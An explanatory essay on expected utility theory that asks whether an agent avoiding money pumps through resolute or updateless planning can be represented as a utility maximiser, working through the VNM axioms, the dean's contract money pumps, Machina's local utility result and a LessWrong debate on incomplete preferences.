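# Can an agent that avoids money pumps by sticking to a plan be described as maximising expected utility?

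## The axioms, money pumps and choosing by plan

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights the numbers by how probable the outcomes are, and prefers the option with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences have this form exactly when they meet four conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. The money-pump argument is a well-known attempt to show that a rational agent must meet them. According to this argument, someone can lead an agent that violates an axiom through a series of trades until it has paid for something it could have kept for free. But an agent that settles on a whole plan at the start and then carries it out can avoid the losing trades without changing its preferences. Can such an agent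 still be described as maximising expected utility, and in what sense? And if it can avoid money pumps, what reason does it still have to obey each axiom?

### The four axioms and the theorem

An outcome is a final result, in as much detail as the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes: a one-in-two chance of $3 million and otherwise nothing is a lottery, and so is $1 million for certain. Write L ≿ M when the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M when it strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M when it is indifferent. The expression pL + (1−p)N stands for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms, much as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, set them out, are these:

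- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, L ≿ M or M ≿ L.
- Transitivity: the comparisons form a ranking. If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery exactly matches anything between them. If L ≿ M ≿ N, there is a probability p such that pL + (1−p)N ∼ M.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. For every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N.

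All four axioms are easy to violate, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an everyday example for each. Someone violates completeness if they have no preference between an apple and an orange but are not indifferent between them either. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates transitivity if they cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefer three. They are then indifferent between one and two lumps and between two and three, but not between one and three. Someone violates continuity if they would like a second candy bar but would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get it. Someone violates independence if they prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of lotteries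 is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into both.

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries. They satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x, and the sums run over all outcomes. The function is unique up to scale and origin: if u does the job, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and nothing else does.

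The proof constructs the utility function, which is simple when there are finitely many outcomes. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For any outcome in between, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is p. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of the worst outcome and an outcome with utility 0.7. By independence, the agent can swap the latter for its matching gamble, which turns the whole lottery into a 0.35 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The lottery's expected utility is also 0.35. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the larger chance.

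The theorem shows that u exists if an agent's preferences obey the axioms. It doesn't apply to the person with the apple and the orange, and it gives that person no reason to change. One way to defend the axioms is to argue that each is plausible on its own. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate independence by asking us to imagine that the coin which decides between N and the other lottery has already landed, out of sight. If it came up for N, our choice makes no difference, and if it did not, we want L rather than M, so we may as well choose L. But the person who takes the certain million does so to avoid any risk of ending up with nothing, and the mixed lotteries carry that risk whatever one chooses, so the mixing does make a difference to that person. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply a reason to obey the axioms that even someone with these preferences would have to accept.

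### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson opens with a story set in 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. He also prefers B to C, and A to B, because in each case the first is more prestigious and pays only a little less. He slips the dean $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is already suggesting C again.

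Philosophers and economists draw such problems as decision trees. A choice node is a point at which the agent acts. A chance node is a point at which some event outside the agent's control, such as the toss of a coin, settles which way things go. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A policy, or plan, fixes what the agent does at every choice node it might face. If we stop the dean after one round, his tree has three choice nodes and no chance nodes, and any refusal ends it, so there are four places to finish:

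| Trades the candidate accepts | Contract at the end | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, full professor at $5,000 | $0 |
| One | C, assistant professor at $6,000 | $20 |
| Two | B, associate professor at $5,500 | $40 |
| Three | A, full professor at $5,000 | $60 |

A souring of an option A, usually written A⁻, is the same option made slightly worse. The last row is a souring of the first. The candidate prefers each row to the one above it, and he also prefers the first row to the last. For this to hold, the bribes must be too small to reverse his preferences. Gustafsson ensures this with a separate principle, that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so would pay at least a tiny amount to have X rather than Y. Without this principle, the candidate could avoid the pump by never paying for anything.

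The candidate in the story chooses myopically. He treats each offer as if it were the only choice he would ever make, and each time the trade looks good. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he has a dynamic choice problem, because each choice seems to serve his concerns well but the series serves them badly. Money-pump arguments of this kind are old. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* cites Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) for the view that cyclic preferences are irrational because they are exploitable.

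The dean still has an unfair advantage, since he knows which offers are coming and the candidate does not. Losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't show that you are irrational. Gustafsson therefore requires a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality to show that there is a possible situation in which someone who violates the requirement, but is otherwise rational, pays for something they could have kept for free, even though they know the whole decision problem from the start. A money pump is a decision problem in which this happens. So we should suppose that the candidate knows the whole decision tree from the start, and ask again what he does.

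### Foresight and resolve

Suppose the candidate is sophisticated, meaning that he predicts his later choices and takes them into account now, working back from the end of the tree (backward induction). At the third node he would pay to turn B into A. Knowing this at the second node, he sees that trading C for B means ending up with A and $60 poorer, whereas refusing leaves him with C for $20. He prefers the latter, so he would refuse. The choice at the first node is therefore between C for $20 and A for nothing, and he takes C and makes no further trades.

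Rabinowicz analyses a tree of this shape and finds that the sophisticated chooser avoids the money pump. This holds however the candidate ranks C for $20 against A⁻. If he preferred A⁻, he would foresee himself trading at both later nodes, compare A⁻ with A at the first node, and refuse to trade. More generally, a sophisticated chooser who accepts the first trade has correctly foreseen the outcome, so he must prefer it to what he already has.

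An agent with foresight can avoid the dean's scheme, but better schemes still work. Rabinowicz found in 1997 that an exploiter who keeps repeating any offer the agent turns down can pump a sophisticated chooser with cyclic preferences, and Gustafsson gets the same result by putting the exploitative offer first. To conclude that the preferences themselves are irrational, we need further premises, which Gustafsson carefully lists. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could keep for free. The second is that if certain preferences would force you to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, so it does not matter if such exploiters are rare. The third is that the agent reasons by backward induction, at least at nodes it can reach without having already chosen irrationally. The remaining premise matters most for planners.

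This is decision-tree separability, which some of the literature calls consequentialism. It holds that what is rational at a choice node depends only on the parts of the tree that can still be reached from it. Consider the candidate at the third node, who holds B and has paid $40. He can still end up with either B for $40 or A for $60. He would take A if he faced this choice with no earlier choices or chances before it, so separability implies that he should take A here too. It no longer matters that he could once have had A for nothing, or what he may have decided at the first node.

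A resolute chooser rejects this. Resolute choice, which the philosopher Ned McClennen championed, means adopting a plan and following it even where one would choose otherwise without it. Before the dean makes his first offer, the resolute candidate looks at the four rows of the table, settles on one, and carries out the plan that leads there. If he settles on the associate professorship, he accepts two trades and refuses the third, although he would have accepted the third had it been offered on its own. If he settles on keeping A, he refuses the first trade. How someone with cyclic preferences should select a row is a separate puzzle, since for each row there is another he prefers. But any sensible rule excludes the last row while the first is available, and that is enough to avoid the pump.

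The candidate's resolve protects him here, rather than his planning. Gustafsson also describes a naive chooser, who compares the available plans, picks a good one and starts on it without asking whether he will later depart from it. A naive candidate may well set out for the associate professorship too. At the third node he compares the plans again, finds only two left, and pays his last $20 for the contract he started with.

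Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence each have separability as a premise, which he defends against several versions of resolute choice only after presenting those arguments. For continuity, he has only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument", in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. Separability is not a premise of this argument, and is relevant only because the argument assumes the other three axioms. An agent who rejects separability has therefore not answered the objection to paying the fixed sum.

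### Keeping a plan and ignoring evidence

Keeping to a plan is different from refusing to learn from what happens along the way, as a decision tree with a chance node shows. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The tree starts with a chance node. With probability one third, the agent gets nothing and the tree ends; with probability two thirds, it reaches a choice between the certain $1 million and the even chance of $3 million. At the start, the plan to gamble gives a one-in-three chance of $3 million (two thirds of one half) and the plan to play safe gives a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so the agent prefers the plan to gamble. Once it has passed the chance node, however, it would prefer the certain $1 million.

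A sophisticated agent foresees this and expects to play safe, while a resolute agent keeps to its plan and gambles. The resolute agent can do so without pretending that the chance event is still open. It knows that it got through, and it has updated its probability of getting the $3 million from one third to one half in the ordinary way.

Updateless choice goes further, because it doesn't require the agent to have committed to a plan earlier. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) treat a policy as a map from observations to actions. An updateless agent ranks these policies using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, then takes the action that the best policy prescribes for its actual observation. In the tree above, the updateless agent also gambles, because it prefers the plan to gamble when it uses its prior probabilities.

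Resolute and updateless agents can act differently when they first consider a problem after it has begun. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once it is released, only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it, and the researcher will release it only when quite sure that the agent would pay. After the release, paying is cheaper than refusing. But an agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus, so the updateless agent refuses even after seeing that the virus is out. A resolute agent also refuses if it resolved to do so before the researcher made the prediction. If it first considers the matter after the release, it has no earlier plan to follow, and the best plan from then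 on is to pay.

Resolute and updateless agents act alike in most money pumps, because by definition the agent knows the whole tree at the first node. Pumps against cyclic or incomplete preferences need not contain any chance nodes, and without them the agent has nothing to learn along the way. Pumps against violations of independence do contain chance nodes, but the agent makes its plan before any of them resolve, so it adopts the plan that its prior probabilities favour. The two kinds of agent act differently in counterfactual mugging, where a reliable predictor asks the agent for money after a coin has landed the wrong way, and the agent hears of the arrangement only then.

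## What it means to represent a policy by a utility function

The dean's candidate can escape the pump with his cyclic preferences intact by deciding at the start to stop at the associate professorship. But someone who watched him accept two trades and refuse the third might say that he acts like a man who likes the associate professorship best, and such a man could well be maximising utility. If that describes the candidate well, it is hard to see what difference his cyclic preferences still make. Whether it does depends on how much of his behaviour the description has to cover, and people who argue about this have often had different amounts in mind.

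### The exchange under *Why Not Subagents?*

In *Why Not Subagents?*, a post that started a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, John Wentworth considers two friends who choose a pizza together and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. No utility function describes the pair. Toppings between which they have no preference would need equal utilities, so anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni must have a higher utility than mushroom.

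Wentworth argues that both friends would expect to do better if they committed in advance to more complete preferences. He concludes that any agent that avoids dominated strategies is a utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if it does worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another the agent could have followed. In *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, Elliott Thornley (EJT) objects that Wentworth considered only agents that veto trades in this short-sighted way. An agent can instead follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule and never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

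In *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen took this rule to be roughly the same as updateless choice. The agent ranks whole policies as far as its preferences allow, picks one that no other policy beats, and carries it out without reconsidering. He inferred that such an agent is immune to money pumps and that its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an agent with complete preferences. He thought that if the rule works against every money pump, it removes most of the justification for the VNM axioms, including transitivity, though he was only about 80% sure he had understood the matter.

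Another commenter then issued a challenge to find an agent that (a) could be pumped if it acted naively on its preferences, (b) can escape by updateless choice without modifying those preferences, and (c) could not then be represented as having modified them. If there is no such agent, updateless choice recovers most of the behaviour that the axioms require, and it hardly matters that the agent never accepted them.

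Gillen conceded much of this. He said that an agent with cyclic preferences can be represented as satisfying the axioms once it has chosen a plan that stops short of a full cycle. He thought independence might be an exception, because the money pump against agents that violate it relies on their updating on new information.

Thornley denied that a utility function can represent the planner with cyclic preferences, at least if we hold the objects of preference fixed. His reason applies to the dean's candidate too. At the third node the resolute candidate reliably refuses to exchange B for A⁻, though he would reliably take A⁻ over B in a stand-alone choice. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to rank B above A⁻ and A⁻ above B.

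Gillen wondered in reply whether he was misusing the word "representable". He had meant that any single sequence of actions the agent produces could also have come from an agent that maximises a utility function over outcomes and has the same model of the world. The model has to be the same because an observer who could also adjust the agent's beliefs would have even more freedom to make the actions look sensible. On this meaning, the candidate's two trades and a refusal are representable, and it doesn't matter what he would do if somebody unexpectedly offered him B or A⁻. Thornley was talking about both situations together, so each of them is right in his own sense of the word.

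### Two free trades and a refusal

Thornley and Gillen also disagreed about a smaller case, in which an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B⁺, a slightly improved B. All the trades are free. Thornley held that an agent following the Caprice Rule could do this, but an agent with complete preferences could not.

He assumes that each trade reveals the agent's preference between the two things traded. The agent trades A for B and then trades back, which he takes to show that it likes each at least as much as the other. If its preferences are complete, it must therefore be indifferent between them. It strictly prefers B⁺ to B, so by transitivity it should strictly prefer B⁺ to A and accept the last trade. An agent with incomplete preferences need not do either, because it may have no preference between A and B and none between A and B⁺, even though it prefers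 B⁺ to B.

But suppose the agent knew from the start that all three offers were coming. Let u(A) = 1, u(B⁺) = 1/2 and u(B) = 0. The agent can finish with any of the three, and it finishes with A, which has the highest utility. The detour through B doesn't change that utility. Gillen pointed out that an agent for whom A is a maximum may act this way, since a utility maximiser need not take the shortest route to the outcome it wants.

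He is right about the single run. An agent that looks ahead may trade for B because of what it can get afterwards, so the trade doesn't always reveal what it thinks of B. Max Harms, replying to Thornley about a similar tree, observed that an agent might swap A for B only to get A⁺ later, and that an onlooker couldn't rule out that it simply likes swapping. If each trade cost a penny, the run would be harder to defend, because the agent would end up with a slightly worse version of what it started with.

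To show that no utility function fits, Thornley needs more choices than this one run contains. Suppose we offer the agent many separate choices, and it always takes B⁺ over B but sometimes takes A and sometimes the alternative when choosing between A and B or between A and B⁺. A utility maximiser that takes either of two things must give them equal utility, so u(A) = u(B) and u(A) = u(B⁺), and B⁺ cannot have more utility than B. As in the pizza example, a utility function on the three outcomes could fit any one of these patterns of choice, but none fits all of them.

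"Representable" can therefore mean at least three things. An agent's behaviour is representable in a single run if some utility function accounts for the sequence of actions it took. Its policy is representable in one tree if some utility function makes the whole policy optimal in that decision problem, including what the policy prescribes if chance events turn out differently. Its policy is representable across trees if the same utility function makes it optimal in every decision problem the agent might face. The VNM theorem gives a function of this last kind because it starts from preferences between all lotteries.

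None of these senses requires the agent to calculate with the function. Utility had a more substantial role in an older theory. *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) recounts Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 proposal that wealth has a subjective value which rises more slowly as wealth grows, and that people should judge a gamble by the expected amount of this value. On Bernoulli's account, someone might refuse an even chance of winning $21,000 or losing $20,000, despite its expected gain of $500, because the loss would matter more to them than the win. Bernoulli derives preferences from utilities, whereas in the VNM theorem we start with preferences and construct utilities to fit them. To ask whether an agent can be *described* as maximising expected utility is to ask whether such a construction is possible, so we have to decide which behaviour it must fit and what it may use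 as an outcome.

More utility functions fit an agent's behaviour when there is less behaviour to fit. The VNM function is unique up to scale and origin because it has to order all lotteries. Fishburn points out that when the set of lotteries is less rich, other functions may also represent the preferences. The sequence of free trades gives us hardly any comparisons, so any function that assigns A at least as much utility as B and B⁺ will fit, whatever gap it puts between them.

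### Functions that fit any policy

With no further conditions, any policy can be represented as maximising expected utility. If every outcome has a utility of 5, every policy has an expected utility of 5 and is therefore optimal, including the policy of the candidate who pays the dean $60 for the contract he already had. But a constant function makes every choice a tie, so it can't explain why the agent reliably makes one choice rather than another. In the argument from the third node, Thornley assumes that a reliable choice needs a strictly higher utility. Without that assumption, a function with u(B) = u(A⁻) would fit both of the candidate's choices.

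Ruling out ties does not help much if we may choose the outcomes as we like. Take a decision tree and count as an outcome the whole history of a path through it: every offer, every choice, every result of a chance event. Now take any deterministic policy, meaning one that never randomises, and define

u(h) = 1 if the policy can produce the history h, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

However the chance events turn out, an agent that follows the policy produces one of the histories with utility 1. The policy's expected utility is therefore 1, and no policy can do better. Another policy matches it only if it is certain to produce histories from the same set, which requires making the same choice at every node the original policy could reach. The two policies can therefore differ only at nodes the agent will never reach.

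The construction works for a sensible plan and a foolish one alike. For the candidate who makes all three trades, the history "paid $20, paid $20, paid $20, ended as full professor" has utility 1 and "kept the full professorship" has utility 0. (For a policy that randomises it works less well. Both results of the agent's own coin toss get utility 1, so the policy is optimal, but so is a policy that always chooses one side.)

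This is why Thornley adds the proviso about the objects of preference. When the outcomes are histories, having A after three payments and having A from the start are different outcomes, and an agent may value them in any way at all. Thornley remarks elsewhere that we can define preferences by choices and still usefully predict what an agent will do in other circumstances, provided that we say something about the objects of preference. The indicator function gives no such predictions, because we need the policy to write the function down and can then learn from it only what the policy already did.

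So let the outcomes be what the agent itself cares about, such as a contract and a sum of money, and suppose for the moment that the tree has no chance nodes. Every policy then leads to one definite outcome, and a function that gives this outcome the highest utility makes the policy optimal. That still includes the candidate who pays $60, if we are willing to say that he likes the full professorship better when he has paid $60 for it. The natural restriction is that u must rank every outcome above its sourings. With that restriction in force, the first three rows of the dean's table still fit. For the candidate who stops at the associate professorship, these numbers will do:

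| Where he could finish | Utility |
|---|---|
| B, having paid $40 | 3 |
| A, having paid nothing | 2 |
| C, having paid $20 | 1 |
| A, having paid $60 | 0 |

The last row of the dean's table can never come first, because A for nothing is also available and has to rank higher. In general, for a tree without chance nodes, a function of the restricted kind makes the policy optimal exactly when the agent avoids the pump, meaning that it does not end up with a souring of something else it could have had. Gillen's concession to the challenger is therefore correct for such trees, whether the agent's preferences are cyclic or incomplete. The representation is not trivial, because no such function exists for an agent that falls for the pump. But the table above ranks B for $40 over A for $60, and in a stand-alone choice between the two the candidate would take A.

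### A smooth ranking looks like expected utility from close up

Chance nodes make the problem harder. A policy now leads to a lottery over outcomes, so it is no longer enough to give one outcome the highest utility. The utilities must give the policy's lottery an expected utility (the sum of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities) at least as high as that of every other lottery available in the tree. An agent that violates independence may rank lotteries by a more complicated rule, and there is no obvious reason why a weighted sum should agree with it.

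Let V be a function that assigns a number to every lottery, so that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when V(L) ≥ V(M). Expected utility is the special case in which V(L) = Σ L(x)·u(x), where L(x) is the probability of outcome x and u(x) is its utility. In the years before Fishburn wrote, theorists developed many theories that allow V to take other forms, in response to growing evidence that people's considered judgements systematically violate the VNM axioms. The economist Mark Machina showed in 1982 that, under fairly mild conditions, expected utility still approximates the agent's preferences among lotteries close to any given lottery.

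Suppose that V is smooth, so that when we change the probabilities in a lottery L by a small amount, the change in V is very nearly a weighted sum of the changes in probability. Let u_L(x) be the weight on outcome x. These weights make up the local utility function of V at L, and they are the partial derivatives of V with respect to the probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of them makes no difference, because the changes in probability always add up to zero. Just as a curved surface looks flat from close up, a smooth V looks approximately like expected utility near any lottery L, with u_L as the utility function.

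Suppose also that the agent can randomise between policies for free, by tossing a coin of any bias before it starts and following one policy on heads and another on tails. Then if it can obtain the lotteries L and M, it can also obtain every mixture (1−t)L + tM, so the available lotteries form a convex set.

Now let L\* be the lottery that V ranks highest among those available, write u\* for the local utility function there, and let M be any other available lottery. Move a small fraction t of the way from L\* towards M. Because V is smooth,

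V((1−t)L\* + tM) − V(L\*) = t · Σ (M(x) − L\*(x))·u\*(x) + a remainder that shrinks faster than t.

The mixture is available and L\* is the best available lottery, so the left-hand side cannot be positive. If the sum on the right were positive, the left-hand side would be positive too for small enough t. So the sum is zero or negative, which means that

Σ L\*(x)·u\*(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u\*(x).

Since M could have been any available lottery, the agent's chosen lottery maximises the expectation of u\*, and its policy is optimal for u\* in this tree.

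This is a much better result than the one about histories, because it uses the agent's own outcomes and V need not have the expected-utility form anywhere. If V always ranks a chance of A above the same chance of A⁻, then moving slightly towards A is always better than moving slightly towards A⁻. The local utility of A is therefore at least as high as that of A⁻, so waste never raises utility. For an agent whose only departure from the axioms is a smooth violation of independence, Gillen's exception seems to disappear, at least within one tree and with free randomisation, and we can describe the agent as having adopted u\*.

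The function u\* is the slope of V at L\*, so we can find it only once we know which lottery the agent has chosen. It does not explain the choice, and the agent could not use it to find a plan without already having the plan. L\* may also be only tied for optimal under u\*. If the agent strictly prefers to randomise between two policies, the expected utility of the mixture is the average of the two policies' expected utilities. That average can be the maximum only if both policies reach it, so following either policy without randomising would be equally good under u\*.

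The result also depends heavily on its assumptions. Since V gives every lottery a number, and numbers form a ranking, an agent has a V only if its preferences are complete and transitive. Neither the pair with the pizza nor the candidate with his three contracts has a V. Smoothness is a strong form of continuity, and the person who would accept no risk of death for a candy bar violates continuity. The result recovers the probability-weighted sum that independence would otherwise have supplied, but only at the lottery the agent chooses. It assumes that planners' preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't be a reason to think they are.

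### The mother who pays to toss a coin

The result can fail without free randomisation. In a well-known example of Machina's, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either, because the toss gives both a fair chance. Suppose that she can randomise only by paying someone a penny to use their coin, and that she thinks the toss is worth the penny.

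She has three options: to give the treat to Abigail, to give it to Benjamin, or to pay and toss. Write a and b for the outcomes in which Abigail and Benjamin get the treat and she keeps her penny, and a⁻ and b⁻ for the same outcomes with the penny gone. A utility function that makes paying for the toss optimal must satisfy

½u(a⁻) + ½u(b⁻) ≥ u(a) and ½u(a⁻) + ½u(b⁻) ≥ u(b).

But if the function ranks outcomes above their sourings, then ½u(a⁻) + ½u(b⁻) is less than ½u(a) + ½u(b), which is at most the larger of u(a) and u(b). At least one of the two conditions therefore fails, so no utility function that values an extra penny can represent her policy, even in this one small tree.

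Her ranking can be perfectly smooth. Suppose she multiplies Abigail's chance of the treat by Benjamin's, and subtracts 0.01 times the probability that she pays the penny. At a fair toss each child's chance is one half, and the partial derivatives give a local utility of 0.5 to a and b and 0.49 to a⁻ and b⁻. This is how her options compare, with a free toss added:

| Option | Her own ranking, V | Expected local utility |
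|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abigail | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give the treat to Benjamin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pay a penny and toss | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Toss for free, if she could | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the free toss is available, she chooses it, and it ties for the highest expected local utility, as the proof requires. If it isn't, she pays for the toss, although its expected local utility is the lowest in the table. The proof fails at the step where the agent moves a small fraction of the way towards another lottery. She cannot mix paying for the toss with a small chance of just giving the treat to Abigail, because choosing between the two at random would need a second coin.

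The mother is close to what the challenger asked for. Suppose that after each toss she may pay another penny to toss again. If the coin favours Abigail, she must choose between giving Abigail the treat and tossing again. If she acts naively on her preferences, she will toss again after every result, each time paying a penny for a fair chance that both children have already had. If she resolves to toss once and abide by the result, she pays only one penny and her preferences don't change. We can't represent her as having switched to preferences that maximise expected utility unless we say that she dislikes having pennies or that her outcomes include the fairness of the procedure.

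The mother is a counterexample even under Gillen's test, which covers only a single run. Suppose we see her pay, the coin land for Abigail, and Abigail get the treat. A utility maximiser with the same beliefs about the coin would not have paid if it ranked outcomes above their sourings. Gillen was right to suspect that independence is special, but the failure here has nothing to do with new information. It arises before the coin lands, because she values a mixture more than either of the things mixed. The example is fragile, though, because a mother who has her own coin can again be represented by a utility function in this tree.

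### One tree at a time

Each construction above works for only one decision problem. The numbers for the dean's candidate fit the dean's tree. The local utility function fits the lottery that comes out best in a given tree, but another tree may have a different best lottery, where V has a different slope. If the slope were the same at every lottery, V would be an expected utility and the agent would satisfy independence.

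We can see this with the resolute agent that gets past a one-third chance of nothing and then, as planned, takes an even chance of $3 million over a certain $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, that policy is strictly optimal only if a third of u($3 million) exceeds two thirds of u($1 million), so $3 million must have more than twice the utility of $1 million. But in a stand-alone choice between the same two options, the agent takes the certain $1 million, which is strictly optimal only if $3 million has less than twice the utility of $1 million.

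Each tree therefore has its own utility function, and the two functions contradict each other. An observer who saw only the first tree could say that the agent had given up its old preferences and become more willing to take risks. The observer would then wrongly predict that the agent will gamble in the stand-alone choice too. One could avoid the contradiction by including a description of the whole tree in every outcome, so that a single indicator function covered every tree. But then no two trees would share an outcome, and the agent's behaviour in one tree would give us no reason to expect anything in another.

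## Cyclic preferences: refusing every trade

An agent with cyclic preferences also needs a different utility function in each tree, and we can show this without chance events. We can use the dean's candidate as the agent, but the first scheme he faced is a poor test of resolve because he can avoid it through foresight alone. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) calls a scheme of that shape the Standard Money Pump. In its version, the agent trades A for C, then C for B, then B for A⁻, so only the last trade costs money. The paper then describes the Upfront Money Pump, which works against agents with foresight.

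### Paying at the first offer

The candidate again holds A and knows in advance what the dean will offer. As before, he prefers A (full professor) to B (associate), B to C (assistant) and C to A, and he would still prefer A to B if A cost him $20. The dean has three offers:

1. The candidate may pay $20 to keep A, which leaves him with A⁻.
2. If he refuses, he may exchange A for B at no charge.
3. If he refuses again, he may exchange A for C at no charge.

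Accepting any offer ends the matter. If he refuses all three, he keeps A and pays nothing.

A sophisticated candidate accepts the first offer, although it looks absurd to pay $20 for the contract he already has. He works back from the end of the tree. At the third node he would take C, which he prefers to A. At the second node he is therefore in effect choosing between B and C, and he would take B. The first node is then a choice between A⁻ and B, and he prefers A⁻. So he pays the $20 to stop himself from exchanging A for B at the second node.

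The loss can be much larger. Suppose the agent keeps each preference in the cycle even when the preferred option costs one cent more than the other, whatever the two prices are. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then add more offers at the front of the tree. The last three offers are now A for three cents, B for two and C for one. The offer before those is C for four cents, the one before that is B for five, and so on round the cycle, with each offer costing a cent more than the one after it.

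 The first offer is then to keep A for $1,000,000.02, and by the same backward reasoning the sophisticated agent accepts it.

One objection to backward induction is that it often relies on predictions about what an agent would do after choosing irrationally, when he might no longer trust himself to choose well. This is a fair objection to Rabinowicz's older pump with repeated offers. In the Upfront Money Pump, however, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the tree, so we need only assume that the candidate stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, as long as he has made no irrational choice. Suppose that refusing is rational at both of the first two nodes. Then he would reach the third node without a mistake and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing at the second node was irrational. Now suppose only that refusing is rational at the first node. Then he would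 take B at the second, and since he prefers A⁻ to B, refusing at the first node was irrational too.

Another objection is that the candidate does nothing wrong by paying. He can't make his later self refuse C, so he never had the option of keeping A for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable given the candidate's preferences, but he blames the preferences, because their cyclic structure is why the candidate can't count on keeping A. But a resolute candidate with the same preferences can count on keeping A, so the cycle can't be the whole reason.

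### Keeping A for nothing

The resolute candidate compares the four possible endings, settles on A, and refuses all three offers. Only the last refusal takes any resolve, because he would take C in a stand-alone choice between A and C. He would keep A if the dean offered him only A⁻ or only B. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to refuse C at the third node, but this refusal lets the candidate keep both his contract and his $20.

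A utility function easily fits his policy in this tree. Let u(A) = 3, u(A⁻) = 2, u(B) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Someone who maximised this function would refuse every offer without needing any resolve. The function also ranks A above its souring. An observer who saw only the Upfront Money Pump could reasonably conclude that the candidate likes the full professorship best.

The observer would then expect him to keep A in a stand-alone choice between A and C, but he takes C. No single utility function can make both choices strictly optimal, because the tree requires u(A) > u(C) and the stand-alone choice requires u(C) > u(A). Thornley makes the same kind of point about B and A⁻ in the Standard Money Pump.

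This conclusion also follows without the pumps. In three stand-alone choices, the candidate picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function representing these choices would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. Resolve can't change what he does, because each tree has a single choice node and he has no earlier plan to stick to. An agent that keeps its cyclic preferences and acts on them in stand-alone choices therefore can't be represented as maximising expected utility across trees, even if it avoids losing money to the dean.

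### Withdrawing a contract he would have refused

The resolute candidate also violates a more basic condition on choice, which economists call contraction consistency or Sen's property α. The condition requires an agent that would choose an option from one menu to choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. A utility maximiser always satisfies this condition, because the option with the highest utility on a menu also has the highest utility on any smaller menu that includes it. The candidate chooses A from a menu of A, A⁻, B and C, but not from a menu of A and C.

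*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) recounts Amartya Sen's result that choices fit a binary preference relation, which compares options two at a time, exactly when they satisfy property α (contraction consistency) and a companion condition about enlarging menus. So we can't describe an agent that violates α as always choosing the best options according to a fixed set of pairwise comparisons, let alone according to a utility function.

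The candidate could not avoid this by choosing another contract. If he chooses B from the full menu, he violates α because he would reject B in favour of A if those were the only two options. If he chooses C, he violates α because he would reject C in favour of B if offered only those two. Because his preferences are cyclic, he would reject any contract he chooses from the full menu if offered some smaller menu containing it.

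This makes him easy to steer, because withdrawing a contract he would never accept can change his choice. Suppose the dean wants him to take C, the assistant professorship. The candidate plans to keep A and would refuse B if the dean offered it. But if the dean withdraws B, the remaining endings are A, A⁻ and C. He prefers C to A, and presumably to A⁻, so he now takes C.

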